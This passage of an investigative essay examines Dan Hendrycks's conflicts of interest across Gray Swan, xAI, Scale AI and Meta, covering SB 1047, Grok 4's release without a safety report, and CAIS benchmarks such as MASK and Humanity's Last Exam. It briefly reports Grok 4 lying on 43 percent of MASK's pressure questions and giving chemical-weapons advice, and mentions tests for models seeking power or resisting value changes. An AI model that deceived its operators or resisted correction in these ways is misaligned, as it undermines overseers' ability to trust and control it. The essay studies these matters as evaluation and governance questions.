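Recusal would have been more awkward, because testing was central to the bill and stepping back from everything relevant to Gray Swan would have removed Hendrycks from most of the campaign. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund knew the bill well and could perhaps have testified instead. Hendrycks could have stayed out of decisions about tests and audits while still working on other provisions, such as the public computing cluster.

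The simplest way for Hendrycks to avoid the conflict was to take no equity in Gray Swan. He had already taken none in xAI, and he told TIME in 2023 that his terms there were meant to avoid conflicts of interest, so he understood the problem and knew a way to deal with it before Gray Swan launched. Perhaps he saw a company that tested AI models as part of the same work as CAIS, while a company that built them clearly needed to be kept at a distance. He has not explained the difference in the statements discussed here.

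Founding Gray Swan without equity would probably have cost him less, at least on paper, than giving up the stake after launch, since young companies tend to be worth more once they have products and customers. It would also have protected all of his advocacy for the bill, but few people would have noticed, and nobody would have cited it as a sacrifice. The later divestment was a more impressive gesture because he had let the conflict develop first.

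### Proof of motive or admission of a conflict

Alexander sees the episode as part of the reason Hendrycks has a reputation for being "incorruptible". The argument is good even without the mistaken $20 million figure. If Hendrycks had supported SB 1047 mainly to make money from Gray Swan, he could have responded to the criticism by keeping his shares and waiting for people to lose interest, or by leaving the public campaign to his staff. Either way, he would still have profited if the law helped the company. Instead, he gave up the shares within days, though no law required it, and went on supporting the bill.

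The divestment may have cost the director a lot of money. Gray Swan later grew, so a founder's stake could have become valuable even though SB 1047 never became law. How much he lost depends on the size of the stake and what, if anything, he received for it.

The divestment is good evidence that in July 2024 he cared more about the bill, or about his standing as an advocate, than about the shares. It is weaker evidence about whether the prospect of money had affected his advice in the preceding months, because a person can want a law for public reasons, look forward to making money from it, and choose the law when he can no longer have both.

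Critics can also point out that opponents of the bill were using the shares against it, and that Hendrycks stood to lose credibility with legislators and the press if he kept them. Even someone who cared mainly about his own influence might have given up a stake in a new company to protect that influence. On this view, he divested because he had been found out, and the divestment is weak evidence of what he would have done if nobody had objected.

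His own replies strengthen the criticism. If the distinction he drew between the bill's audits and Gray Swan's work had been a sufficient answer, he would not have needed to divest eight days later. He had taken no equity in xAI as a safeguard, yet he campaigned for SB 1047 while holding shares in a company the public did not yet know about.

Selling the shares does not show that he admitted bias. People sometimes sell shares to end a distraction while still believing that the complaint is unfair. Treating every divestment as a confession would also be a bad rule, because it would give others in the same position a reason to keep their shares. The critics do not need a confession, since nobody disputes that he owned the shares while he campaigned for the bill.

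Both complaints came up in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One reader quoted Alexander's sentence about the $20 million and objected to the word "trolls". The reader suggested that the critics might have noticed a real conflict of interest, added that even a vitriolic critic is not necessarily a troll, and asked for evidence that these critics had only wanted to cause trouble. The replies addressed other parts of the comment, especially its mockery of the youth group Encode Justice.

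Another reader wrote that Hendrycks "was caught with his hand in the cookie jar and only then divested". Alexander replied only to the comment's complaint that his post contained no arguments for SB 1047, pointing out that he had linked to an earlier post with those arguments.

Hendrycks announced that he would give up his Gray Swan shares only after other people had complained about them. The reader was right about that order of events, but the cookie jar image is unfair in one respect. Owning part of a safety company is not stealing, and Gray Swan itself had published Hendrycks's name and title on its website.

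## The advisory role at xAI

Hendrycks held no shares in xAI, so he could not profit from it as he might have from Gray Swan. The doubts about this role are that he might have gone easy on xAI because he advised it, and that his involvement might have made xAI look more careful than it was. Both doubts became pressing in July 2025, when xAI released its model Grok 4 without a safety report and Hendrycks publicly defended the company's testing.

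### How he joined the company

In the spring of 2023, after reports that Musk was planning an AI company, Hendrycks published a warning in the CAIS newsletter, which he edits, that a new developer would probably increase competition and leave less time for making AI safe. He then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company intended to approach safety. TIME reported that this exchange led to his recruitment and that he did not meet Musk until late in the process. Hendrycks said he raised the danger of competition at that meeting and that Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race."

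Peters and Roth reported Hendrycks's appointment for The Verge in July 2023, in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*. According to VentureBeat, Musk had already played a key role in persuading AI leaders to sign CAIS's statement on extinction risk that May.

Hendrycks told TIME that the newsletter's warning still stood. He expected xAI to become a leading developer because of Musk's wealth, and he would rather advise it on making its systems as safe as possible. He took $1 a year and no equity to avoid a conflict of interest.

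His argument assumes that xAI would have become a leading developer without him, and that his advice would change what it did. The first assumption was reasonable, since Musk could buy the computing power without a safety adviser. The second was a guess in 2023. The argument also leaves out what the company might gain from being associated with him, and it would justify advising any company that was going to build powerful AI anyway.

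### What an outside adviser could decide

In a guide to xAI's leadership that November, Beltran (2023) placed Hendrycks on the company's advising team. Musk was the only listed director, so Hendrycks had no vote and no independent board to turn to if Musk rejected his advice. A conference biography from SCAI describes him as holding the role "independently", which is consistent with his not being an employee but gives little indication of his authority. The known terms cover pay and equity, but not any right to see test results or delay a release.

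In its February 2025 draft safety policy, xAI (2025) planned to make named "risk owners" responsible for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It also allowed itself to release a model that exceeded one of its own limits if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The draft gave outside advisers no role in that judgment.

Hendrycks could only try to persuade xAI or resign. Resigning would have cost him a dollar a year in salary, and the press would probably have covered it, since it had covered his appointment. The terms he chose made it easier for him to leave than it would be for an adviser with valuable shares. But he would also have lost his access, which was his reason for taking the role.

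### The Musk connection and SB 1047

The role became a political issue in June 2024, six weeks before the dispute over Gray Swan. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein* (2024) described SB 1047 as backed by people connected to Musk, then a potential ally of Donald Trump. These backers included Hendrycks and the Future of Life Institute, which had received millions of dollars from Musk.

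Semafor did not report that Musk had any part in the bill, and Hendrycks's comments suggested that he did not. Speaking for CAIS, Hendrycks told Semafor that it might make sense not to ally with Trump if Trump took a strong stance against AI safety. Musk and Trump had already discussed a possible advisory job for Musk in a second Trump administration, so a loyal Musk adviser might have avoided saying this in public.

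It is also hard to see how the bill would have favoured xAI, which would have faced the same duties as any other developer of a covered model. An expensive law can help a company that can comply more cheaply than its rivals, but xAI was young and, as events in 2025 showed, behind its rivals in documenting its safety work. The charge of financial interest was much weaker for the Musk connection than for Gray Swan. Hendrycks's role at xAI was also public knowledge throughout the campaign, unlike his role at Gray Swan.

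Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, two days before the Assembly voted. Fortune (2024) reported that he called it "a tough call" and wrote that California should probably pass it. He also said he had supported AI regulation for more than 20 years.

In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander writes that Elon Musk's endorsement of the bill excited him most. Opponents had portrayed the bill as an attempt by Democrats to hold back technology, and Musk was hard to describe that way. Alexander guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit, but Musk's long interest in AI risk could explain the endorsement on its own. If Alexander is right, Hendrycks's connection to Musk helped win the bill one of its most useful supporters, even though it had also exposed the bill to Semafor's criticism.

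### CAIS's tests in xAI's draft framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers signed commitments to be open about their models' capabilities and how they assessed risks. The draft Risk Management Framework of 10 February 2025 was xAI's first attempt at such a policy. It covered malicious use and loss of control, and applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop.

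The draft relied heavily on tests from CAIS. It gave example limits for eight tests or parts of tests, and five of these came wholly or partly from CAIS researchers:

- Two were the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons.
- VCT consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Hendrycks and two CAIS colleagues wrote it with outside virology experts.
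- MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure.
- A group of "utility function" tests would measure whether a model wants power or resists changes to its values. The draft cited a CAIS paper, *Utility Engineering*, for the idea behind them.

The reference list in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists Hendrycks as a co-author of MASK and VCT. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) identifies Richard Ren, first author of MASK, and Nathaniel Li, first author of WMDP, as CAIS researchers. That paper introduces another CAIS benchmark on which xAI has reported Grok's scores.

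The dates suggest that xAI did more than choose well-known tests, because whoever wrote the draft had access to unpublished research. The MASK paper came out in March 2025, a month after the draft, which cites it under a different title. The VCT paper followed in April, yet the draft already gave scores on the test for expert virologists and for the best models as of January. Hendrycks is the most likely source because he co-wrote both papers and was xAI's safety adviser. The VCT scores could also have come from SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped create the test and worked with xAI.

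The draft also listed "circuit breakers" as a safeguard xAI might use. These interrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something dangerous. Hendrycks had developed the technique with other founders of Gray Swan. He had announced seven months earlier that he was giving up his stake in the company, so he no longer had an evident financial reason to recommend the technique.

xAI described its main tests as public benchmarks, and there is no sign that it paid CAIS to use them. A researcher still gains standing when a major developer adopts his tests, and he may be slow to see their weaknesses. Hendrycks had helped write the exam and was also advising one of the companies taking it. Against that, he probably knew more about these tests than anyone xAI could have hired, and a company that ignored its adviser's field of expertise would have had little use for him.

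### The release of Grok 4

xAI had promised an updated framework within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025. It had not published one when it launched Grok 4 on 9 July. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk and his team did not mention this in their hour-long launch demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

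Developers usually release a major new model with a system card, or model card, that describes their safety tests and the results. In a Fortune article of 17 July, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) wrote that xAI had published no such card for Grok 4 and that its representatives did not answer questions about whether one existed.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He objected that there was no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities, and that it was unclear whether Grok had received any safety training. He said Grok would give advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that he also criticised its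 "companion mode" for encouraging emotional dependence.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. He acknowledged problems with OpenAI's and Google's safety reporting but argued that both companies at least tested their models before release and documented the findings, while xAI did not. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for extra safeguards.

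Hendrycks replied on X that it was "false" to say xAI had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results.

His reply contradicted Marks's suggestion that xAI had done nothing to assess safety. It did not address the complaint about documentation, because outsiders still could not see what xAI had tested or found. Hendrycks may have had a duty of confidentiality to the company, as advisers often do, that prevented him from publishing the results himself. He could still have called on xAI to release them, and the head of a nonprofit that campaigns for safety standards would normally be among the first to do so, but in these accounts he did not.

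During the dispute, Hendrycks also defended xAI with a claim that the company had not made itself, that it had done internal testing. The summary at the top of the Fortune article attributes this claim to xAI, but in the article itself only Hendrycks makes it. A reader could easily mistake his statement for xAI's, or think that a safety nonprofit had vouched for the tests.

### The critics' own interests

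Barak and Marks both worked for companies that compete with xAI. Barak acknowledged this, writing that he had been reluctant to post about a competitor's safety but that "it's not about competition". Their financial interest was larger than Hendrycks's, because their employers paid them salaries and he received a dollar a year.

The critics worked for xAI's rivals, which is a reason for caution about words like "reckless". The rivalry matters less for their central complaint, since anyone could check whether xAI had published a system card. Outsiders could not check Hendrycks's claim, so his interest in the company mattered more in deciding how much to believe him.

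Others who did not work at a rival lab found similar problems. An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong tested Grok 4 and concluded that it had no meaningful guardrails. Microsoft warns customers on *Grok 4*, a page in its catalogue of AI models, that the model was less aligned in its tests than others it sells directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests. Microsoft has a large investment in OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but it was also selling access to Grok 4 and had a commercial reason to describe it favourably.

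### What xAI published in August

On 20 August 2025, six weeks after launching Grok 4, xAI published the model's card and the finished framework, which was more than three months late. The model card shows that xAI had by then tested Grok 4 for several dangerous capabilities, which supports Hendrycks's account. But it doesn't date the tests, so it can't show that xAI ran them before the launch.

The table compares the example limits from February with Grok 4's scores in August. On the first five tests, a higher score means more dangerous knowledge or skill, and on MASK it means more lying.

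| Test | CAIS involvement | Example limit, February | Grok 4, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology) | Yes | 15% | 60% |
| WMDP, biology | Yes | 65% | 87% |
| BioLP-bench (errors in lab procedures) | No | 20% | 47% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Yes | 50% | 79% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | No | 30% | 43% |
| MASK (lying) | Yes | Under 50% | 43% |

These scores do not show that xAI broke its own rules, because the February limits were examples in a draft that did not apply to Grok 4, and they were meant for a model with working safeguards. xAI ran the first five tests with the safeguards off to measure the model's capabilities. The scores do answer Marks's question about extra safeguards. Expert virologists average about 22 percent on VCT, and xAI wrote that it had added filters against bioweapons because of the model's strong biological abilities. If xAI had these results at launch,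 it had the kind of information the critics were asking for.

With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's main set. But xAI attributed much of this to a refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. The card describes the product as it was in August and does not report how Grok 4 would have done with the instructions it had in July, when Barak complained.

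The finished framework, which xAI (2025) published on the same day, had only two numerical limits for releasing a model. Grok could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied on fewer than half of the questions in MASK. xAI had dropped the draft's example limits for VCT, WMDP and the utility function tests, and it no longer listed circuit breakers. CAIS's research still supplied most of the tests for dangerous knowledge, but it had less influence on whether xAI would release a model.

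In MASK, the tester gives the model a situation in which lying would be useful, asks it separately what it believes, and compares the two answers. Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs on 43 percent of 1,000 questions and passed because the limit was half. That limit is very generous for a test of honesty.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI pursuing goals that could lead to disaster. A model might be truthful in MASK's scenarios and still behave dangerously when acting on its own. A later edit to the LessWrong version notes that xAI did not disclose whether Grok 4 had met the other limit, on restricted questions.

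The first criticism applies to CAIS as well as to xAI. Measuring honesty is sensible, because a model that deceives its operators would be harder to control. But xAI had made MASK, a CAIS benchmark, its only numerical safeguard against loss of control, and a single test of honesty is not enough for that. An adviser who had not helped design MASK might have found it easier to tell the company so. Hendrycks's advice was private, so he may have told xAI anyway.

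### Press coverage of a Musk adviser

Journalists often identified Hendrycks by his connection to Musk. The Verge reported in a 2023 headline that he was advising "Musk's xAI", and Goldman called him "Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer" in a headline a year later. CAIS listed both articles on its website, so it evidently did not mind the association. SCAI listed xAI as his affiliation at the top of his biography, although his main job was running CAIS.

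The advisory role brought CAIS attention. An adviser to Musk is more newsworthy than the director of a research nonprofit, and some readers will have come across CAIS's work because of Musk. But people who distrust Musk may also distrust the research, especially CAIS's benchmarks. If a Grok model outscored rival models on a CAIS test, their developers could point out that CAIS's director advised xAI.

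There is no evidence that he biased a test in xAI's favour. The score of 43 percent for lying was bad publicity for xAI, and other researchers can run MASK and WMDP. But anyone reading a headline about a Musk adviser's research would have to look into the methods to learn this.

### Influence from inside, or borrowed credibility

The bluntest version of the charge that Hendrycks lent xAI credibility appears on Wolfshead Online, a personal blog whose author writes that Musk bought insurance against moral scrutiny. The blog is a weak source for Musk's motives, and xAI could have chosen someone safer for that purpose, since Hendrycks's newsletter had just criticised the whole venture. Musk might also have sincerely wanted safety advice. Whatever he intended, the company benefited in July 2025, when Hendrycks vouched for tests that nobody outside it could see.

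Hendrycks has a reasonable case too. Without him, xAI might have written a vaguer framework, or none. The unpublished research in the February draft is good evidence that CAIS's work, probably through him, affected which dangers the company measured. The tests also lasted, as xAI (2025) still referred to WMDP in its next framework, dated 31 December, and was still using a modified version of MASK the following spring, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

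xAI's reporting improved as well. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) carry the dates on which the company released those models, in September and November. After the six-week gap for Grok 4, that was real progress on the thing Barak and Marks had complained about.

It is much less clear that Hendrycks caused these disclosures. He had been advising xAI for two years when it released Grok 4 without a card, and the company published one after its rivals publicly criticized it. xAI had also made its commitments in Seoul, and it wrote the December framework to comply with a new California law on frontier AI, which took effect the next day. His advice may have helped xAI respond faster or better, but the timing fits outside pressure more closely.

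The evidence from 2026 is mixed. xAI said it penalised harmful tendencies such as deception while training Grok 4.20, which goes further than telling a finished model to be honest. But xAI wrote that the primary purpose of its card for the later Grok 4.5 was to describe the model's capabilities, meaning its strengths and limitations, whereas safety tests took up most of the Grok 4 card.

There was also a global uproar before the summer of 2026 over people using Grok to digitally undress others, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Neither numerical limit in the August framework concerned this kind of abuse. Hendrycks's work has focused on catastrophic risks, so the scandal is poor evidence about the quality of his advice, though it is better evidence about how carefully xAI released its products.

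The most serious allegations come from Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who became president of CAIS in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, that month. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its management. In October 2026 he told the New York City Council that his boss had dismissed safety work as useless and that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. According to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026), a SpaceX manager at the hearing replied that she did not know about the incident.

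Kim is suing the company, so he has an interest in being believed. If his account is accurate, xAI fired him within weeks of publishing a framework that promised to protect employees who reported concerns about whether the company was following it. Senior people at xAI would also have been resisting safety work while Hendrycks was advising them on it. There is no public account of whether Hendrycks knew about the conflict at the time or tried to help.

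Kim's appointment meant that for about five months, CAIS's president was suing xAI while its director advised the company. Hendrycks had obligations to both sides and would have needed to stay out of any xAI work related to the case. But a nonprofit that wanted to protect its director's relationship with Musk would have been unlikely to choose Kim as its president. The hiring is some of the best evidence that the advisory role did not stop CAIS from antagonizing xAI.

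By November 2026 Hendrycks had lost faith in some of his earlier methods. Hours after his advisory roles ended, he told the New York Times' DealBook Summit that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that he now wanted an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. His complaint was about the industry in general, and it is a little unfair to Musk, who had personally endorsed SB 1047. But governments would have to impose a pause on all the leading developers at once, and an adviser to one of them could do little to bring that about.

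## The advisory roles at Scale AI and Meta

Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, in November 2024, less than four months after Gray Swan announced that he would give up his shares. Goldman reported the role after it appeared on his LinkedIn profile. He told her that it came without equity and paid "12x my xAI role—namely $12 a year instead of $1."

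He was more open about this role than he had been about Gray Swan. News coverage of his appointment reported that he was paid $12 a year and held no shares, and CAIS linked to Goldman's article from its website. The pay was very unlikely to sway him, but CAIS was also doing research with Scale, and some of that research scored models made by companies that he advised or that bought data from Scale.

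### What Scale sold and why it wanted an adviser

Developers train their models partly on examples that people have written or corrected. A chemist might write a hard question with a worked solution, or mark the better of two chatbot answers. Scale recruits such people and sells what they produce. Meta's *Alexandr Wang*, a company biography of Scale's founder, credits Scale with helping to develop nearly every leading model. The biography is promotional, but even if it overstates how many developers Scale worked with, Scale would still have been helping to test its own customers' products.

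Goldman thought Hendrycks could be useful to Scale because he knew people throughout the AI industry and was close to Elon Musk, whom Donald Trump had just chosen to lead the new Department of Government Efficiency. Scale already had a link to the incoming administration through its managing director, Michael Kratsios, who had been chief technology officer in Trump's first term. Goldman wrote that Hendrycks's appointment might strengthen these ties, but she did not report that he lobbied anyone for Scale. He could be useful without lobbying, because customers and officials may take a company's safety work more seriously when a well-known safety researcher advises it.

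Hendrycks gave a simpler reason, saying that he and Scale had spent the past year collaborating on research and on testing models' safety and capabilities. Researchers from Scale worked on WMDP and MASK, the CAIS tests that xAI later used in its draft safety framework. The partnership gave CAIS access to Scale's staff, money and experience in recruiting experts. This access was worth far more than the adviser's pay, and CAIS could have lost it if Hendrycks had fallen out with the company.

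### Who built and paid for Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known product of the partnership is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions that Phan and colleagues introduced in January 2025. By then, leading models were scoring above 90 percent on MMLU, the benchmark that had helped establish Hendrycks's reputation, so it could no longer distinguish between them. HLE's questions are harder than MMLU's. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of an ancient tombstone inscription.

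A later version of the paper appeared in Nature as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by CAIS, Scale and the HLE Contributors Consortium. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions supplied the questions. CAIS and Scale designed the exam together, ran the website that collected the questions and paid for the work. Hendrycks supervised the work with Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and Summer Yue, who led research at Scale.

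The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The paper does not specify how CAIS and Scale divided the cost. If Scale paid half, it spent $250,000 on prizes, about 20,000 times what it paid Hendrycks in a year. The prize money went to the question writers, but CAIS got a famous benchmark and shared the cost with Scale.

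Scale also benefited from HLE, which was the first leaderboard on its website in June 2025, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. An exam that the best models fail is good advertising for a company that sells expert-written data to improve them. The paper also notes that OpenAI and Google had both included HLE in reports on their models. Developers cite such scores to compare their models with rivals', so the exam soon mattered commercially to companies that had not helped make it.

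### xAI's use of the exam

xAI was one of the companies that used HLE in this way, when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in AI models, puts Grok 4's score at about 25.4 percent. The Nature paper gives 21.6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4. If all three models faced the same questions under similar conditions, Grok 4 was about four points ahead of Google's model and level with OpenAI's next one.

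Hendrycks was advising xAI the whole time he was supervising the exam. He held no shares in the company, so he would not have made money from a high score. But he owed the exam's users a fair test while advising a company whose models it tested. OpenAI and Google had good reason to ask whether a competitor's adviser should supervise a test of their models, even if he did nothing to help xAI. The case differed from that of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had funded, because xAI did not fund HLE.

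The Grok 4 launch also shows how a CAIS benchmark could help a company whose safety reporting was poor. xAI promoted the model with its score on HLE, a CAIS test of academic knowledge, but took another six weeks to publish its scores on CAIS's tests of dangerous knowledge. CAIS had released HLE to the public, so it could not control who cited it.

### How the exam limited favouritism

HLE's safeguards were mainly meant to make the exam accurate and hard to cheat on, but some also limited what a biased organiser could do.

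| Stage | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Tests on leading models, then two rounds of expert review | Organisers helped make the final choice |
| Marking answers | Each question has a known answer, and an OpenAI model checks responses against it | Some of the official answers may be wrong |
| Preventing cheating | A private set of questions, kept apart from the public ones | Someone with access could leak them |
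| Publishing scores | Public questions and testing code, so that others can repeat the test | Companies can choose which of their results to advertise |

Marking left little room for favouritism, since a model either gives the expected answer or does not. Publishing the questions also let outsiders look for mistakes. FutureHouse, a research organisation, argued that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. In a review of questions on biology, chemistry and health, the Nature paper found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. It estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4 percent for the public exam as a whole. Such errors make small differences between models' scores less meaningful, but there is no obvious reason they would help xAI.

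The choice of questions could have helped xAI by accident. Before accepting a question, the organisers tried it on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They rejected questions with exact answers if any of these models got them right, and multiple-choice questions if more than one did. They did not try the questions on models from xAI or Meta at this stage.

Suppose two equally good models can each answer 10 of 100 proposed questions, including five that both can answer. If the organisers remove every question the first model can answer, it scores zero on the remaining 90, while the second still gets five right, or nearly 6 percent. The second model looks better only because the organisers did not filter against it.

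The effect on Grok 4 was probably much smaller. It came out months after the organisers had chosen the questions, as did the competing models from OpenAI and Google. Those companies' new models may still have shared some weaknesses with their old ones, which would have given xAI a slight advantage. This could have been unintentional, since the models in the filter were among the best available and choosing them would have helped Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as much as xAI.

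The private questions help show whether a model has memorised answers to the public ones, which can happen if its developer trains it on them, by accident or on purpose. If the model does much worse on the private set, its public score is suspect. But this check would not catch a company that had also seen the private questions, which an organiser who wanted to help could have leaked. Comparing Grok 4's scores on the two sets would therefore be useful but could not rule out a leak. The Nature paper's main results do not include this comparison for any model.

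There is no evidence that Hendrycks or anyone else leaked questions to xAI or otherwise favoured it. The paper's main table of scores omits Grok 4, though it includes GPT-5, which was released later. An organiser trying to promote xAI would very likely have included Grok 4's strong result in the Nature paper.

### What the exam's authors declared

The Nature paper ends with a statement that the authors "declare no competing interests." That is hard to reconcile with their positions. Hendrycks advised xAI and Scale, and other authors worked for Scale, which sold data to developers whose models the exam ranked. The author list identified Scale's employees but gave only CAIS as Hendrycks's affiliation, so readers could not learn from it that he advised two AI companies.

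The list was also out of date by the time the paper appeared. The paper was submitted in May 2025, and Nature accepted it that November. In between, Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. Yue joined Meta too, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025), which misspells her surname. The paper still lists both under Scale, where they had done the work. A reader in January 2026 would therefore not have known that two of the exam's three supervisors had gone to a company that builds competing models, or that the third had been advising another.

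Authors often read "competing interests" as a question about money, and Hendrycks may have thought that $13 a year and no shares did not count. That reading would fit the narrower IRS definition of a conflict. But HLE's users relied on its supervisors to treat every company alike, so a sentence naming the advisory roles would have helped them. It would not have harmed Hendrycks, since both roles were already public.

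### "Superintelligence Strategy" and its authors' interests

In March 2025 Hendrycks and Wang also published a policy paper together, "Superintelligence Strategy", with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly every intellectual task. The paper argued that a country close to building it would alarm its rivals so much that they would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. It called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argued that the threat of sabotage should discourage any country from racing for dominance. For the same reason, it opposed a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.

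The other proposals were more conventional. Governments should track advanced chips and protect the files that contain a model's abilities, to keep both from terrorists and hostile states. The United States should make more of its own AI chips, secure its supply of drones and bring AI carefully into military command.

Each author had interests in this advice. Wang's were the most direct, because Scale sold AI services to the US military as well as data to developers. Scale announced a contract to build AI agents for military planning the month the paper came out. Schmidt had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, and had founded a company that develops military drones. Wang and Schmidt could both gain if the government followed the paper's advice on defence.

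Hendrycks had no known financial stake in the proposals, but he had ties to both of his co-authors on the policy paper. He advised Wang's company, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, had chosen him as an AI2050 fellow in 2023. The fellowship supported his technical research on controlling what happens inside AI models, and it is normal for academics to accept such support.

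The proposals are mixed evidence of bias. More military spending on AI would suit Scale, and opposing a government crash programme would suit private developers, who might lose their best staff to it or come under its control. But a company that owns AI data centres has little reason to spread the idea that foreign governments may bomb them. Stricter chip controls could also deprive AI companies of customers and slow their projects.

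Hendrycks also argued for some of these controls in an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. He said policymakers should prioritize "compute security", which means making sure AI chips go to legitimate users. He also wanted governments to hold companies to their voluntary safety commitments, which would have put more pressure on xAI. These views fit his earlier work on catastrophic risk, so there is no need to assume that Wang or Schmidt persuaded him.

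The profile that accompanies the interview mentions his roles at xAI and Scale, as does a copy of his homepage on Longterm Wiki, which lists "Superintelligence Strategy" among his selected works. Readers could therefore learn that he advised Scale, but they would have to know that Wang ran it to see why that mattered. "Superintelligence Strategy" advised governments on military AI, so the most useful disclosure would have covered all three authors. Schmidt's drone company and Scale's military contracts were more relevant to its recommendations than the $12 was.

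### Wang's move and the role at Meta

Three months after the paper came out, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired Wang. *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder* (Goldman, 2025) described the plan for him to run a new research lab as a bold bid to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025).

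When Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale, the company supplied data to many competing developers, and none of them owned a large part of it. From June 2025, Meta owned nearly half. If Hendrycks was still advising Scale that summer, he was advising a company partly owned by a competitor of xAI, whether or not he had a role at Meta itself.

He later advised Meta, but it is unclear when he started. The copy of his homepage on Longterm Wiki mentions xAI and Scale but not Meta. That copy dates from March 2025 or later, because it lists "Superintelligence Strategy". The Meta role therefore probably began after March 2025, unless he left it off the page, and it had ended by November 2026.

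In September 2026 The Information tagged Hendrycks, along with Zuckerberg, Wang and Nat Friedman, in *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue*. Meta was trying to make Hatch, a system that carries out tasks for its user, safe before releasing it. The tag does not show that Hendrycks worked on Hatch, since journalists also name outside experts and critics in such articles, though he would have been an obvious person to consult about its safety.

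No available account reports that Wang recruited him to advise Meta, though their history and the dates make it plausible. He had worked with Wang on HLE and "Superintelligence Strategy" and had advised him at Scale before Wang took charge of AI at Meta. Meta also had other reasons to want advice from a leading safety researcher.

The terms of the Meta role matter more than the introduction, and they cannot be established either. Hendrycks said in November 2024 that he held no equity in any of his advisory roles, but that was probably before he had one at Meta. He may well have asked Meta for the same arrangement, since he had it at both xAI and Scale. If Meta instead paid him a normal fee or gave him shares, he had a financial interest in one of the world's largest AI developers while running a nonprofit that tests and criticises such companies. That would be a much more serious conflict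 than anything known about his roles at xAI and Scale.

Even on token terms, the Meta role added to his divided loyalties. He was still advising xAI, a competitor of Meta, and may have known things about each company that would have been useful to the other. Advising both gave him less reason to favour one over the other, but it did not make him more impartial about OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which he did not advise. By May 2026, Meta was also a customer of Gray Swan, which he had co-founded. If he advised Meta on testing its agents, he could have ended up recommending Gray Swan. He would have made no money from this under the terms Gray Swan announced in 2024, but Meta would still have needed to know about the connection before taking his advice.

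## The November 2026 statement against Anthropic and the end of the advisory roles

On Wednesday 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS launched the MisAnthropic Statement, a public attack on the company. The statement had its own website and a long list of signers. Hendrycks stopped advising AI companies the same day. He also spoke at the DealBook Summit in New York, where, Constantin reported, the moderator, podcast host Michael Barbaro, told the audience that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. His known advisory roles were at xAI, Scale AI and Meta. xAI and Meta both compete with Anthropic, and Meta had bought nearly half of Scale.

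Collecting signatures from dozens of eminent people takes longer than a morning, so CAIS must have prepared its campaign while its director was still advising some of Anthropic's competitors.

### The statement and the share sale

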